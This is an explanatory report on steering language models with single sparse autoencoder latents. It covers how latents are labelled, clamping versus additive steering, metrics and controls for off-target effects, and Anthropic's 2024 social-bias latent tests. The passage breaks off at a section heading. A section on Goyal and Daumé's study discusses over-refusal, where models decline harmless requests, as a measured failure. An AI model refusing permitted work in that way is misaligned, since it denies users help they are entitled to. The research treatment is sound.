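# Off-target effects of steering with a single sparse autoencoder latent

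## Sparse autoencoder latents, their labels, and how one is steered

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, or a "feature" in many papers. Researchers usually give a latent a short label based on the texts on which it is active. They can also steer the model by turning the latent up or down while the model runs, then see how the output changes.

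Steering one latent often changes behaviour that its label does not mention. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic steered 29 latents related to social bias and found that steering one labelled "gender bias awareness" also raised measured age bias. This off-target effect could have several causes. The latent may represent more than its label describes. The model may itself associate the two kinds of bias, so that changing one would change the other whatever method was used. Or the test may be picking up something else, such as a general drop in the quality of the answers. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what a sparse autoencoder computes, where labels come from and how steering changes the model's activations.

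### What the autoencoder computes

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, so at any point the vector holds the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens. Anything a researcher adds to the residual stream at a middle layer is therefore available to every later layer.

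Individual coordinates of this vector mean little. Most work on SAEs starts from two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions. A D-dimensional space has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present in any one passage, the small overlaps between directions cause little interference.

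An SAE built to recover these directions therefore needs more latents than the residual stream has dimensions. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the 3,072-dimensional residual stream of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and kept 32 latents active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

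Write x for the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each latent i:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the latent's encoder vector, aᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The vector b is a learned constant, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, with its length fixed at one. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

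‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises total activation, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Templeton and colleagues used this loss, written here in slightly condensed notation. O'Brien and colleagues instead enforced sparsity by keeping only the 32 largest activations.

Both terms of the loss concern how well and how sparsely the SAE reproduces x, and neither measures the language model's output. Templeton and colleagues describe the loss as only a proxy for their goal of finding latents that people can interpret. A latent's encoder vector determines when it is active, while its decoder direction, a separate set of numbers, is what it contributes to the rebuilt vector. Steering adds the decoder direction.

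The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and this choice affects what counts as one latent. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest Claude dictionary (about 1 million latents) split into two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. The SAE's reconstruction x̂ never exactly matches the activation x, and the difference, x − x̂, is called the error term. The three Claude SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

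### How a latent gets its label

Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so language models write the labels. In the usual method, one model writes an explanation of when a latent is active, and a model then predicts the latent's activations from that explanation. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a paper on a variant of the SAE, credits this method to Bills and colleagues in 2023.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a typical labeling procedure. The researchers rescale a latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and collect the 20 text fragments on which it is most active. They show GPT-4 five of these, with the number for each token, and use its description of when the latent fires as the label. GPT-3.5 then receives the label and predicts the activation of every token in ten other fragments, 640 tokens in total. Five of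 these fragments activate the latent strongly and five are chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The researchers would have preferred to use only random fragments, but a random sample this small would rarely contain strong activations except for the most common latents.

Later pipelines keep much of the same idea and mostly change how labels are tested. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two scores that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model judges whether a whole passage activates the latent; in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens within a passage are the ones that activate it. A label that gets the tokens right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*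 (2026) widens the sample, using up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quartile of the latent's activations. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's. The test set includes harder negatives, texts where the latent does not fire but another with a similar decoder direction does.

A high score is weaker evidence for a label than it looks, because a scorer can do well on some test items without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAEs and their labels. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the pipeline had cropped the text so that the peak activation fell on the centre token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838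 for the language models that did the scoring. This result does not show that the labels are wrong or that the language models used the shortcut, but it does mean that the score should be compared with a label-free baseline.

Even a perfect score would not show what a latent does to the model's output, because no step in any of these procedures observes its effect on the logits. The model that writes the label is given texts and activations, and the model that scores it predicts activations or judges where they fall. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes such interpretations as "*a priori* independent of their influence on model behavior". Templeton and colleagues make the same point about their own example texts, and add that a latent could in principle respond consistently to something and have no function at all.

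Researchers still use labels to decide what to steer. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, describe the usual approach, in which an automatic pipeline labels the latents and the labels then help researchers find useful ones. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this approach, reasoning that labels can fail to predict the effects of steering. They collected the latents that were active while Phi-3 Mini refused a single unsafe request, clamped each one in turn, and kept those that raised the refusal rate. This method selects latents by an observed effect but gives no information about their other effects.

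### Clamping and additive steering

Clamping sets a latent's activation to a chosen value c, whatever the input. The appendix to O'Brien and colleagues' paper gives the operation formally, and it takes four steps. Encode x into activations. Replace the activation z of the chosen latent with c and leave every other activation alone. Decode, which gives x̂ + (c − z)d, since only one term of the sum has changed. Then add back the error term x − x̂. The reconstruction cancels out and what remains is

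x′ = x + (c − z)d

Some implementations leave out the error term, so the next layer receives x̂ + (c − z)d and the model loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Any resulting change in behaviour is unrelated to the chosen latent, but it will look like an off-target effect unless the comparison run also uses the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues keep the error term.

Additive steering is simpler. It adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction and ignores the latent's current activation:

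x′ = x + αd

Clamping is thus additive steering with α = c − z, recomputed at every token. It is identical to adding a fixed α = c wherever the latent is inactive. Since a latent in a sparse dictionary is typically inactive on most tokens, the two methods will often be nearly the same intervention on ordinary text. They differ on the passages the label describes, where the latent was already active.

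The table shows the shift that each method applies to a latent whose activation is 8 on one token and 0 on another. The latent's resulting contribution is in brackets.

| Intervention | Token where z = 8 | Token where z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 5 | −3d (5) | +5d (5) |
| Add 5d | +5d (13) | +5d (5) |
| Clamp to 0 (ablation) | −8d (0) | no change (0) |

Clamping to 5 weakens the latent on the first token and strengthens it on the second. The same clamp can therefore turn the latent down in the texts where the concept was most strongly present, and averaging over a mixed set of prompts would combine the effects of weakening and strengthening it. Adding 5d always pushes in the same direction, but it raises the latent's activation on the first token to 13, which may be higher than it ever goes without steering.

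Papers use different scales for the steering factor, which sets the strength of steering. Templeton and colleagues express clamp values as multiples of the latent's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, and mostly use values between −10 and 10. The encoder never outputs a negative number, but a latent can still be clamped to a negative value, which subtracts the decoder direction. O'Brien and colleagues clamp to 10 or 12 in the SAE's own activation units, so the values in the two papers can't be compared directly.

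Clamping a latent at several times its maximum prevents the weakening in the table, since c is always above z, but the model then runs on activations outside the range of the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results typically required clamps this strong. They suspect this is because they moved one latent at a time, whereas ordinary text would activate several related ones together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The researchers also applied the clamp at every token position of every input, so it acted at full strength even on prompts unrelated to the label.

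### On-target effects, off-target effects and specificity

An on-target effect is a change in the behaviour that the latent's label names, and an off-target effect is a change in any other behaviour. The best-known example involves a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet whose label refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. They showed this with sample outputs, but did not report a count over a set of prompts or measure behaviours unrelated to the bridge.

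The example also shows that whether an effect counts as on-target depends heavily on the latent's label. Talk of the bridge is clearly on-target. A change in how the model describes itself may or may not be, depending on how broadly one reads "descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Likewise, if the "gender bias awareness" latent had been labeled "bias awareness", the rise in age bias would have been on-target, even though the model and the latent would have been the same. Breakdown under heavy steering is off-target for almost any label.

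"Specificity" has two senses in this literature. Templeton and colleagues use it to mean activation specificity, the degree to which a latent fires only on what its label names. They had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of a latent on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). For the Golden Gate latent and three others, all chosen because they were straightforward to interpret, the label fitted strong activations well and weaker ones less well. The Golden Gate latent responded weakly to other monuments and similar bridges. A forum critique, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming latents after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". Both observations can be true if strong activations are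 a small minority. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour.

Causal specificity is the degree to which steering changes only what the label names. Ronge and colleagues, borrowing a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, say that part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role of that concept in the output. A latent can meet both conditions even if steering it also changes unrelated behaviour. Suppose a latent fires only on passages about French cooking, and adding its decoder direction produces recipes but also makes the model more formal and worse at arithmetic. This latent has perfect activation specificity but poor causal specificity. The labelling pipeline would give it an excellent score, and a test that counted mentions of French food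 would confirm the label. Detecting the other changes would require measuring tone and arithmetic too.

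## How off-target effects are measured

A few sample outputs can show that steering a latent produces the behaviour described by its label, as they did for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. To find out what else changed, researchers need to score other behaviours with and without steering. The usual design is a grid with one row per steered latent and one column per evaluation.

### Reading the grid

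Each cell holds the change in one score that follows from steering one latent:

Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

Here m is the evaluation score, M is the unsteered model and M′ is the steered model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) applied this design to the 29 social-bias latents, with columns for nine categories of bias.

A cell is on-target if its column tests what the row's label names, and off-target otherwise. Sorting the cells before running the experiment is safer, because a researcher who has seen a surprising result can often reinterpret the label to cover it. The grid below illustrates how to read the cells, using invented numbers in percentage points.

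| Steered latent | Gender bias | Age bias | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | +9 | +6 | −1 |
| Age bias awareness | +1 | +8 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0 | +5 | −1 |

Steering with the gender latent has an on-target effect of 9 points and an off-target effect of 6 points on age bias. But steering with the bridge latent, which has no obvious connection with age, also raises the age bias score by 5 points. Most of the 6 points may therefore be an effect that any strong steering has on this evaluation, which the gender latent's results alone would not show.

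Each cell also depends on the steering factor, so comparing two latents at the same factor is misleading if one has barely affected its target. It is fairer to steer each latent until the on-target effects are equal, or to plot every column against the factor.

A grid can only reveal effects in the columns it includes. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) reduce this problem by using an SAE's latents as the columns. They compare text from the steered model with text from the unsteered one and measure the difference in terms of those latents. The latents cover far more kinds of effect than nine bias categories do, but their labels have the same weaknesses as the steered latent's label.

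Most grids include some columns for general ability. Four benchmarks come up repeatedly:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
- PubMedQA: yes, no or maybe questions about the findings of biomedical papers.
- TruthfulQA: questions that tempt the model to repeat a common misconception.
- GSM8K: school-level maths word problems with free-form answers.

A score in one of these columns may fall because the model has lost knowledge, started refusing, or stopped answering in the format the scoring program expects, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Steering can also cause a loss that doesn't appear in the score. In one experiment described below, Gemma-2B-Instruct scored 0% on GSM8K before any steering, mostly because it ignored the formatting instructions, so its score could not fall.

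### General, control and robust specificity

Losing accuracy on MMLU and becoming more biased about age are different failures for a "gender bias awareness" latent, and a single average over the off-target columns would hide the difference. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate three dimensions of specificity:

- General specificity: steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
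- Control specificity: steering preserves properties closely related to the target, which the researcher names in advance.
- Robust specificity: those related properties also survive a change in the kind of input, such as adversarial prompts.

Eight of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks in their survey included some check of general specificity, two checked control specificity, and none checked robust specificity.

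Their main case study is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they sound dangerous. The target property is answering these requests, and the control property is still refusing harmful ones. Clamping the refusal latent, as O'Brien and colleagues did, carries the opposite risk, since a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

Goyal and Daumé left out SAE latents, citing evidence that steering with them does worse than steering with directions learned from labelled examples. They instead tested five methods that learn directions from labelled examples. They used four instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 500 test queries per evaluation and results averaged over three runs. DiffMean uses the difference between the average activations on desired and undesired examples. LinearProbe uses the weights of a classifier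 that separates the two, and SSV trains a direction to make the desired answers more likely. ReFT-r1 combines the ideas behind LinearProbe and SSV. PartialOR takes the over-refusal direction and removes its overlap with the direction for genuine refusal.

The table gives their results for Llama-8B-Instruct. The top row gives the unsteered model's scores as percentages, and the other rows give changes from those scores in percentage points. PHTest and the harder ORBench subset measure how often the model answers harmless requests, and the last column shows how safe its responses to harmful requests are.

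| Method | PHTest | ORBench | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84 | 43 | 55 | 45 | 97 |
| DiffMean | +8 | +15 | −7 | +5 | −4 |
| LinearProbe | +10 | +32 | 0 | +2 | −10 |
| SSV | +4 | −21 | −8 | +3 | +1 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 |
| PartialOR | +9 | +57 | −1 | +2 | −3 |

Steering mostly preserved general ability. Across the four models, the only statistically significant losses came from SSV on Qwen-7B-Instruct, where MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33% and GSM8K accuracy from 19% to 2%. Steering also preserved safety on ordinary harmful requests in most cases, except for the 10-point drop for LinearProbe in the table and drops of 7 to 8 points for three methods on Llama-3B-Instruct. But under adversarial prompts, safety fell in all 20 combinations of method and model.

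The good results for control specificity are partly due to the experimental set-up. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, and the researchers chose each steering factor to maximise the gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. Both steps favour preserving refusal. A researcher who picks a latent by its label usually does neither, so there is less reason to expect related behaviours to stay unchanged.

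A drop in a benchmark score can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage of the baseline. Goyal and Daumé's table uses points, while their text often uses percentages of the baseline, so the 29-point MMLU loss on Qwen appears in the text as a 47% drop. Comparing grids from different papers requires converting them to the same units.

### Tests that fix the non-targets in advance

Some benchmarks specify exactly what should stay the same for each target. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses facts about entities, such as a city's country, language and continent, and tests whether an intervention can change one attribute without changing the others.

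The intervention copies a value from another input. Suppose F is the part of the model's activations that is meant to hold the attribute "country". For the prompt "Paris is in the country of", the researchers replace F with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If F holds the country, the answer should change from France to Japan. With the same replacement, the prompt "People in Paris speak" should still produce French. The inserted value comes from a real input, so this method avoids the extreme activations that clamping a latent at several times its maximum can produce.

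For an attribute A, write E for the original entity, E′ for the one that supplies the replacement value, and A(E) for the correct answer for E. Two scores follow:

Cause = share of prompts about A on which the answer becomes A(E′)

Iso = share of prompts about each other attribute B on which the answer remains B(E), averaged over all such B

The overall score gives them equal weight:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

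On Llama2-7B, an SAE reached a Disentangle score of 48.6% on entities held out from training and 46.8% on held-out prompt templates. Replacing the model's whole activation vector at that position scored 40.5% and 39.5%, and the best supervised method scored 60.1% and 65.6%. The Disentangle score is the average of a Cause score and an Iso score. On questions the model already answers correctly, an intervention that does nothing scores 50%, because its Cause score is 0 and its Iso score is 1. The average is therefore hard to interpret without the separate Cause and Iso scores.

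Some of the off-target effects measured with RAVEL probably come from the model rather than the intervention method. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods despite their different training objectives, so the model most likely stores or uses those attributes together. Some of these effects may not be faults. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia, but the Iso score counts the change of continent as an error.

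*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL that selects latents by training a mask for both goals at once. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this version on an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The SAE scored 0.676 for Cause and 0.736 for Iso, an average of 0.706, which is well above the do-nothing baseline.

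SAEBench also includes targeted probe perturbation (TPP). A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations. The researchers take a set of classes, such as professions in a collection of short biographies, and train one probe for each class. For class i they find the latents that contribute most to its probe, ablate them, and test all the probes again. Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of probe j before the ablation and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after ablating the latents chosen for class i. The damage is Dᵢⱼ = Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ, and the score is

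TPP = mean of Dᵢⱼ where i = j, minus mean of Dᵢⱼ where i ≠ j

Ablating the "dentist" latents should damage the dentist probe but not the attorney probe. Karvonen and colleagues print the subtraction in D in the opposite order, which would give a successful ablation a negative score. This report follows Chanin's description instead.

On the same SAE, Chanin measured a TPP score of 0.005 after ablating two latents and 0.345 after ablating 500. With two latents, the target probe lost only half a percentage point more accuracy than the others. A score this low could mean that the two latents did almost nothing or that they damaged every probe about equally, so it helps to look at the separate D values. TPP is also computed entirely from stored activations, without running the rest of the model. It detects changes in what a classifier can predict from those activations, which may not match changes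 in the model's output.

Chanin recommends against using TPP to compare SAEs. With 50 or more ablated latents, the score got worse the longer an SAE trained. On synthetic data with known features, the score with ten ablated latents had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered those features. These results concern the use of TPP to rank SAEs, but they also leave little reason to treat a single TPP score as a measure of causal specificity.

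SAEBench's unlearning test instead sets a limit on off-target damage. It clamps 10 or 20 latents to negative values to remove hazardous biology knowledge, discards every setting that leaves accuracy below 99% on unrelated MMLU questions the model originally got right, and reports the largest loss of biology knowledge among the remaining settings. This suits someone who wants to use steering and can tolerate a known amount of harm. It is less useful for learning what a latent does, because the score excludes the settings with the largest side effects.

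Most of these tests steer sets of latents rather than single ones. Karvonen and colleagues ablate between 5 and 500 latents at a time for TPP. The sets for RAVEL can be far larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applies SAEBench's selection method to the country attribute of cities and obtains between 2,828 and 12,900 latents, depending on the type of SAE. The largest set is about a fifth of that SAE's dictionary. A set can score well even if its latents have off-target effects, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. It may also score poorly because of only a few of its latents. A set's score therefore doesn't apply directly to the single latent that a researcher picks from a list of labels.

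### The controls a claim needs

Suppose that steering the "gender bias awareness" latent raises measured age bias by 6 points. Four comparisons help determine whether the latent is responsible or something else would have produced the same change.

**The unsteered model**, M in the formula for Δ, should receive the same prompts under the same sampling settings as the steered model. Without this baseline, normal behaviour is easy to mistake for an effect of steering. In the appendix by Durmus and colleagues (2024) to Anthropic's post, the unsteered model completes a sentence about asking a nurse a question, and its suggestions include both "she" and "he". A mixture of pronouns after steering would therefore not be evidence that steering had any effect.

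If an implementation leaves out the SAE's error term, the steered model also differs from the original by the reconstruction error, which can shift every column of the grid. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by running the unsteered reconstruction x̂ through the model as their baseline, so the two runs differ only in the latent they ablate. The alternative is to add the error term back, as Karvonen and colleagues do for TPP. They leave it out of RAVEL because including it frequently lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02.

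The two solutions are not quite equivalent. Using x̂ as the baseline isolates the latent's effect, but measures it in a model that has already lost some information. Later layers respond non-linearly, so the same shift could have a different effect in the intact model.

**Random latents at matched strength.** A large shift in any direction may disturb the model, and steering unrelated latents gives an estimate of how much disturbance to expect. The shifts must be the same size, which is |c − z| because decoder directions have length one. Clamping each latent to ten times its own maximum does not match them. If two latents have maxima of 5 and 50, their shifts are 50 and 500 on tokens where both are inactive. The comparison also needs several random latents, because any one might have a large effect of its own. With 20, an effect larger than all of theirs would happen by chance about one time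 in 21, or just under 5%.

Chanin ran a related control on whole SAEs by shuffling the decoder, so that each latent still fired on the same texts but wrote another latent's direction into the model. The automatic score for labels depends only on when a latent fires, so it stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Much of that fall may be general damage to the model, because a shuffled decoder also ruins the reconstruction and SAEBench does not add the error term back for this test.

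In the same experiment, an SAE with random weights and a matched number of active latents scored 0.291 on RAVEL. Chanin also cites Korznikov et al. (2026), who found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on several tests, including causal editing. The results may differ because of how each group built its random SAE. Since they disagree, it seems unwise to assume without checking that a trained latent will beat a random one.

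Researchers can also compare steering with a prompt that has the same aim. For example, they ask the unsteered model to pay attention to gender bias, then measure age bias. If age bias rises about as much as it did under steering, the model probably associates the two biases regardless of the method, and the effect isn't specific to the latent. If it doesn't rise, the latent or the steering is the more likely cause. The comparison only works if the prompt and the latent have on-target effects of similar size. *Mind the coherence gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a commercial latent-steering tool with prompts in this way across several behavioural goals.

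Each control tests a different explanation for an off-target effect, so all of them are needed. If an effect is absent from the reconstruction baseline but appears with random latents, it comes from strong steering in general. If it is absent with random latents but appears with the prompt, that suggests it comes from the model's associations. An effect that remains after all four comparisons is reasonable evidence that the latent represents or does more than its label describes.

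### Chance and sampling noise

Large grids produce apparent effects by accident. A grid of 29 latents by 9 bias categories has 261 cells. If steering had no effect anywhere and the researcher tested each cell at the usual 5% threshold, about 13 cells would pass:

261 × 0.05 ≈ 13

The expected number of false positives is 13 even if the cells are correlated, as cells in the same row are likely to be. Correlation makes the count more variable, though, so one grid might produce three false positives and another thirty. Each additional steering factor adds 261 tests. If a researcher picks out the most striking off-target cell and reports its ordinary p-value, that p-value overstates the evidence because it doesn't account for the cell being chosen from hundreds of tests.

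The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 261 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0002, so a difference must be roughly 3.7 standard errors instead of 2. This will miss some real effects. Another option is to use the grid to find candidates and then test only those on new questions.

How large a difference must be to pass depends on the noise in each cell. Assume that an evaluation has 500 questions and the model answers each one 10 times, for 5,000 answers in total. At 50% accuracy the standard error from sampling is

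√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percentage points. A cell in the grid is the difference between two such scores, one steered and one unsteered, which raises the standard error to about 1 point. A single cell chosen in advance would need to change by about 2 points to pass the 5% threshold. With the correction for 261 cells it would need nearly 4.

These figures account only for randomness in the answers to a fixed set of questions. Ten answers to the same question are not independent evidence about bias in general. In the extreme case where the model gives the same answer to a question all ten times, the 5,000 answers carry as much information as 500, and the standard error for a wider population of questions is 2.2 points. Using the same questions for the steered and unsteered runs removes some of this noise, since hard questions are hard in both.

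Benchmarks that train their own probes or masks add another source of randomness. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. This threshold is about 3.9 times the standard deviation across the five runs. It was 0.075 for RAVEL's Cause score and 0.083 for TPP with 50 ablated latents, where the average score was only 0.094.

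Noise also weakens claims that steering had no side effects. In Goyal and Daumé's results, MMLU accuracy on Llama-8B-Instruct fell by 7 points with DiffMean and 8 points with SSV, but neither drop was significant. These results are consistent with either no loss of ability or a substantial one. To support a claim of specificity, a study needs to report the range of off-target changes consistent with its data, and that range has to be small compared with the on-target effect.

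## Anthropic's 2024 tests of 29 social-bias latents

Anthropic published these tests in October 2024, five months after Templeton and colleagues published their Golden Gate Bridge example. The earlier paper had shown sample outputs, but this time researchers ran the steered model through standard evaluations. They wanted to know whether steering changed the scores that a latent's label would suggest, whether it damaged the model's other abilities, and whether the texts that activate a latent are enough to predict its effects. They called the results mixed.

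### The latents and the steering

All 29 latents come from the largest of the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Durmus and colleagues chose them for the contexts in which they fire, not for the behaviour they produce, and list them in the appendix. Ten have labels about prejudice or a group exposed to it: four on gender and sexuality, three on discrimination or abusive language, two on age and one on disability. Six concern neutrality or balance, three concern political ideologies, and two concern single issues (opposition to abortion, and immigrants taking jobs). Of the other eight, three concern agreement or empathy, three concern ethnicity or culture, one concerns refusal and one concerns harmlessness.

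The 29 latents are only loosely a set of "social-bias latents". None is labeled as relating to physical appearance or socioeconomic status, although the bias benchmark has a category for each. One is labeled "Asian food, cuisine, ingredients, restaurants", so it is a natural control for a test of age bias.

The researchers steered additively across the whole prompt, so steering affected how the model read each question as well as how it answered. They refer readers to Templeton and colleagues for details, but that paper clamped latents instead of steering additively. If the researchers used that paper's scale, a steering factor of 5 means five times the latent's highest activation in the SAE's training data.

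Anthropic's researchers tried nine steering factors between −20 and 20, a range they describe as arbitrary. They sampled 10 answers from the model for every multiple-choice question and based scores on the share of each kind of answer. MMLU and PubMedQA measured general ability, while the other evaluations measured social bias and political opinion.

### What the bias score measures

The social-bias questions come from *BBQ* (2021), short for Bias Benchmark for QA. They were written by hand around documented stereotypes that matter in U.S. English-speaking settings, and they cover nine categories: age, disability status, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race and ethnicity, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

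Each question comes in two versions, one with too little information to answer it and one with enough. In an invented example of the same style, a passage mentions that a 24-year-old and a 78-year-old both started work at a software company, and the question is which of them had trouble with the new tools. The options are the younger person, the older person, and "can't be determined", which is correct given only that passage. The informative version adds a sentence making clear that the 24-year-old struggled, so the correct answer becomes the younger person. The ambiguous version tests whether the model relies on a stereotype when the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the informative version tests whether a stereotype can override a stated fact.

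The bias score looks only at answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

A score of 0 means that the answers split evenly, 100% means that every one fits the stereotype, and −100% means that every one goes against it. For ambiguous questions there is a second step, because a model that rarely guesses does less harm than one that always does:

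s(ambiguous) = (1 − accuracy) × s

On an ambiguous question, naming anyone is a mistake. The factor (1 − accuracy) is therefore just the share of answers that name a person, and the formula simplifies:

s(ambiguous) = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ all answers

This score can rise because a larger share of the model's guesses fit the stereotype, or because the model guesses more often while that share stays the same. Suppose a model answers 200 ambiguous questions and names a person in 40 of them, 30 times in line with the stereotype and 10 times against it. Its score is (30 − 10) ÷ 200, or 10%. If steering makes the model guess twice as often, with 60 answers in line with the stereotype and 20 against it, the score doubles to 20%, although three-quarters of the guesses fit the stereotype in both cases.

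Willingness to guess isn't tied to any one group, so a latent that made the model less likely to choose "can't be determined" could raise the bias score in all nine categories at once. Anthropic reports one score per category and does not separate the two kinds of passage, so its headline figures don't show which of the two changes took place.

The researchers took the political questions, which cover abortion and immigration, from a set of multiple-choice opinion questions written by language models. The score is the percentage of answers that are anti-abortion or anti-immigration.

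### The range from −5 to 5

Accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA showed a similar pattern. The range was the same for all 29 latents on MMLU, which surprised the researchers, and "mostly shared" on PubMedQA, according to the appendix. They called it a "sweet spot" and ran the bias and opinion tests only within it.

If a latent changes age bias at a steering factor that leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged, a general collapse of the model is unlikely to explain the off-target effect. However, both benchmarks test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could keep all its knowledge while becoming more likely to guess about strangers. The tests also used only nine factors across a range of 40, so they locate the edges of the sweet spot only roughly.

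The appendix gives an example of steering the "gender bias awareness" latent at different factors, using a request to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". At factor 0, the model gives six completions, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At factor 5, it gives one completion, with "she", and a note that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession but that there are many male nurses too. At factor 12, which is outside the sweet spot, the model doesn't complete the sentence. Its response opens with a greeting, moves on to the shortage of men in elementary teaching, and ends in a garbled question.

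The move from nurses to schoolteachers fits the texts that activate this latent. Templeton and colleagues show several, which describe gender imbalances in jobs, such as female nurses outnumbering male ones, or women making up most schoolteachers and men most professors. At factor 12, the model writes this kind of text instead of answering the user's request. An evaluation that counted mentions of gender in the workplace would score this output as successful steering.

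### The main effects

The table gives the changes that Anthropic's researchers report as the factor goes from −5 to 5. They write all the changes with "%", but they describe a fall from 25% to nearly 0% for the left-wing latent as a decrease of 25%, so all the figures in the table are given as percentage points. The last column shows whether each change is on-target, judged from the latent's label alone, and some of those judgements are debatable.

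| Steered latent | Measure | Change from −5 to 5 | Does the label name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10 | Yes |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13 | No |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50 | Yes |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 | No |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9 (direction not given) | Yes |
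| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 | Broadly |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | −25 | Broadly |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25 | Arguably |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 (32% to 50%) | Arguably |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 | Arguably |

The gender latent's off-target effect is larger than its on-target effect. The latent with an abortion label moved the answers on immigration about 5.5 times as much as the latent with an immigration label (21.6 ÷ 3.9). In both cases, someone who chose evaluations based on the labels would have missed a large effect.

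These figures measure the change from steering a latent down to steering it up. Steering it only upward from its normal state would produce part of each change, perhaps about half if the response is roughly symmetric around zero. The 5.5-fold comparison also uses the same steering factor for both latents, which may not steer them equally strongly.

### Why a gender latent might raise age bias

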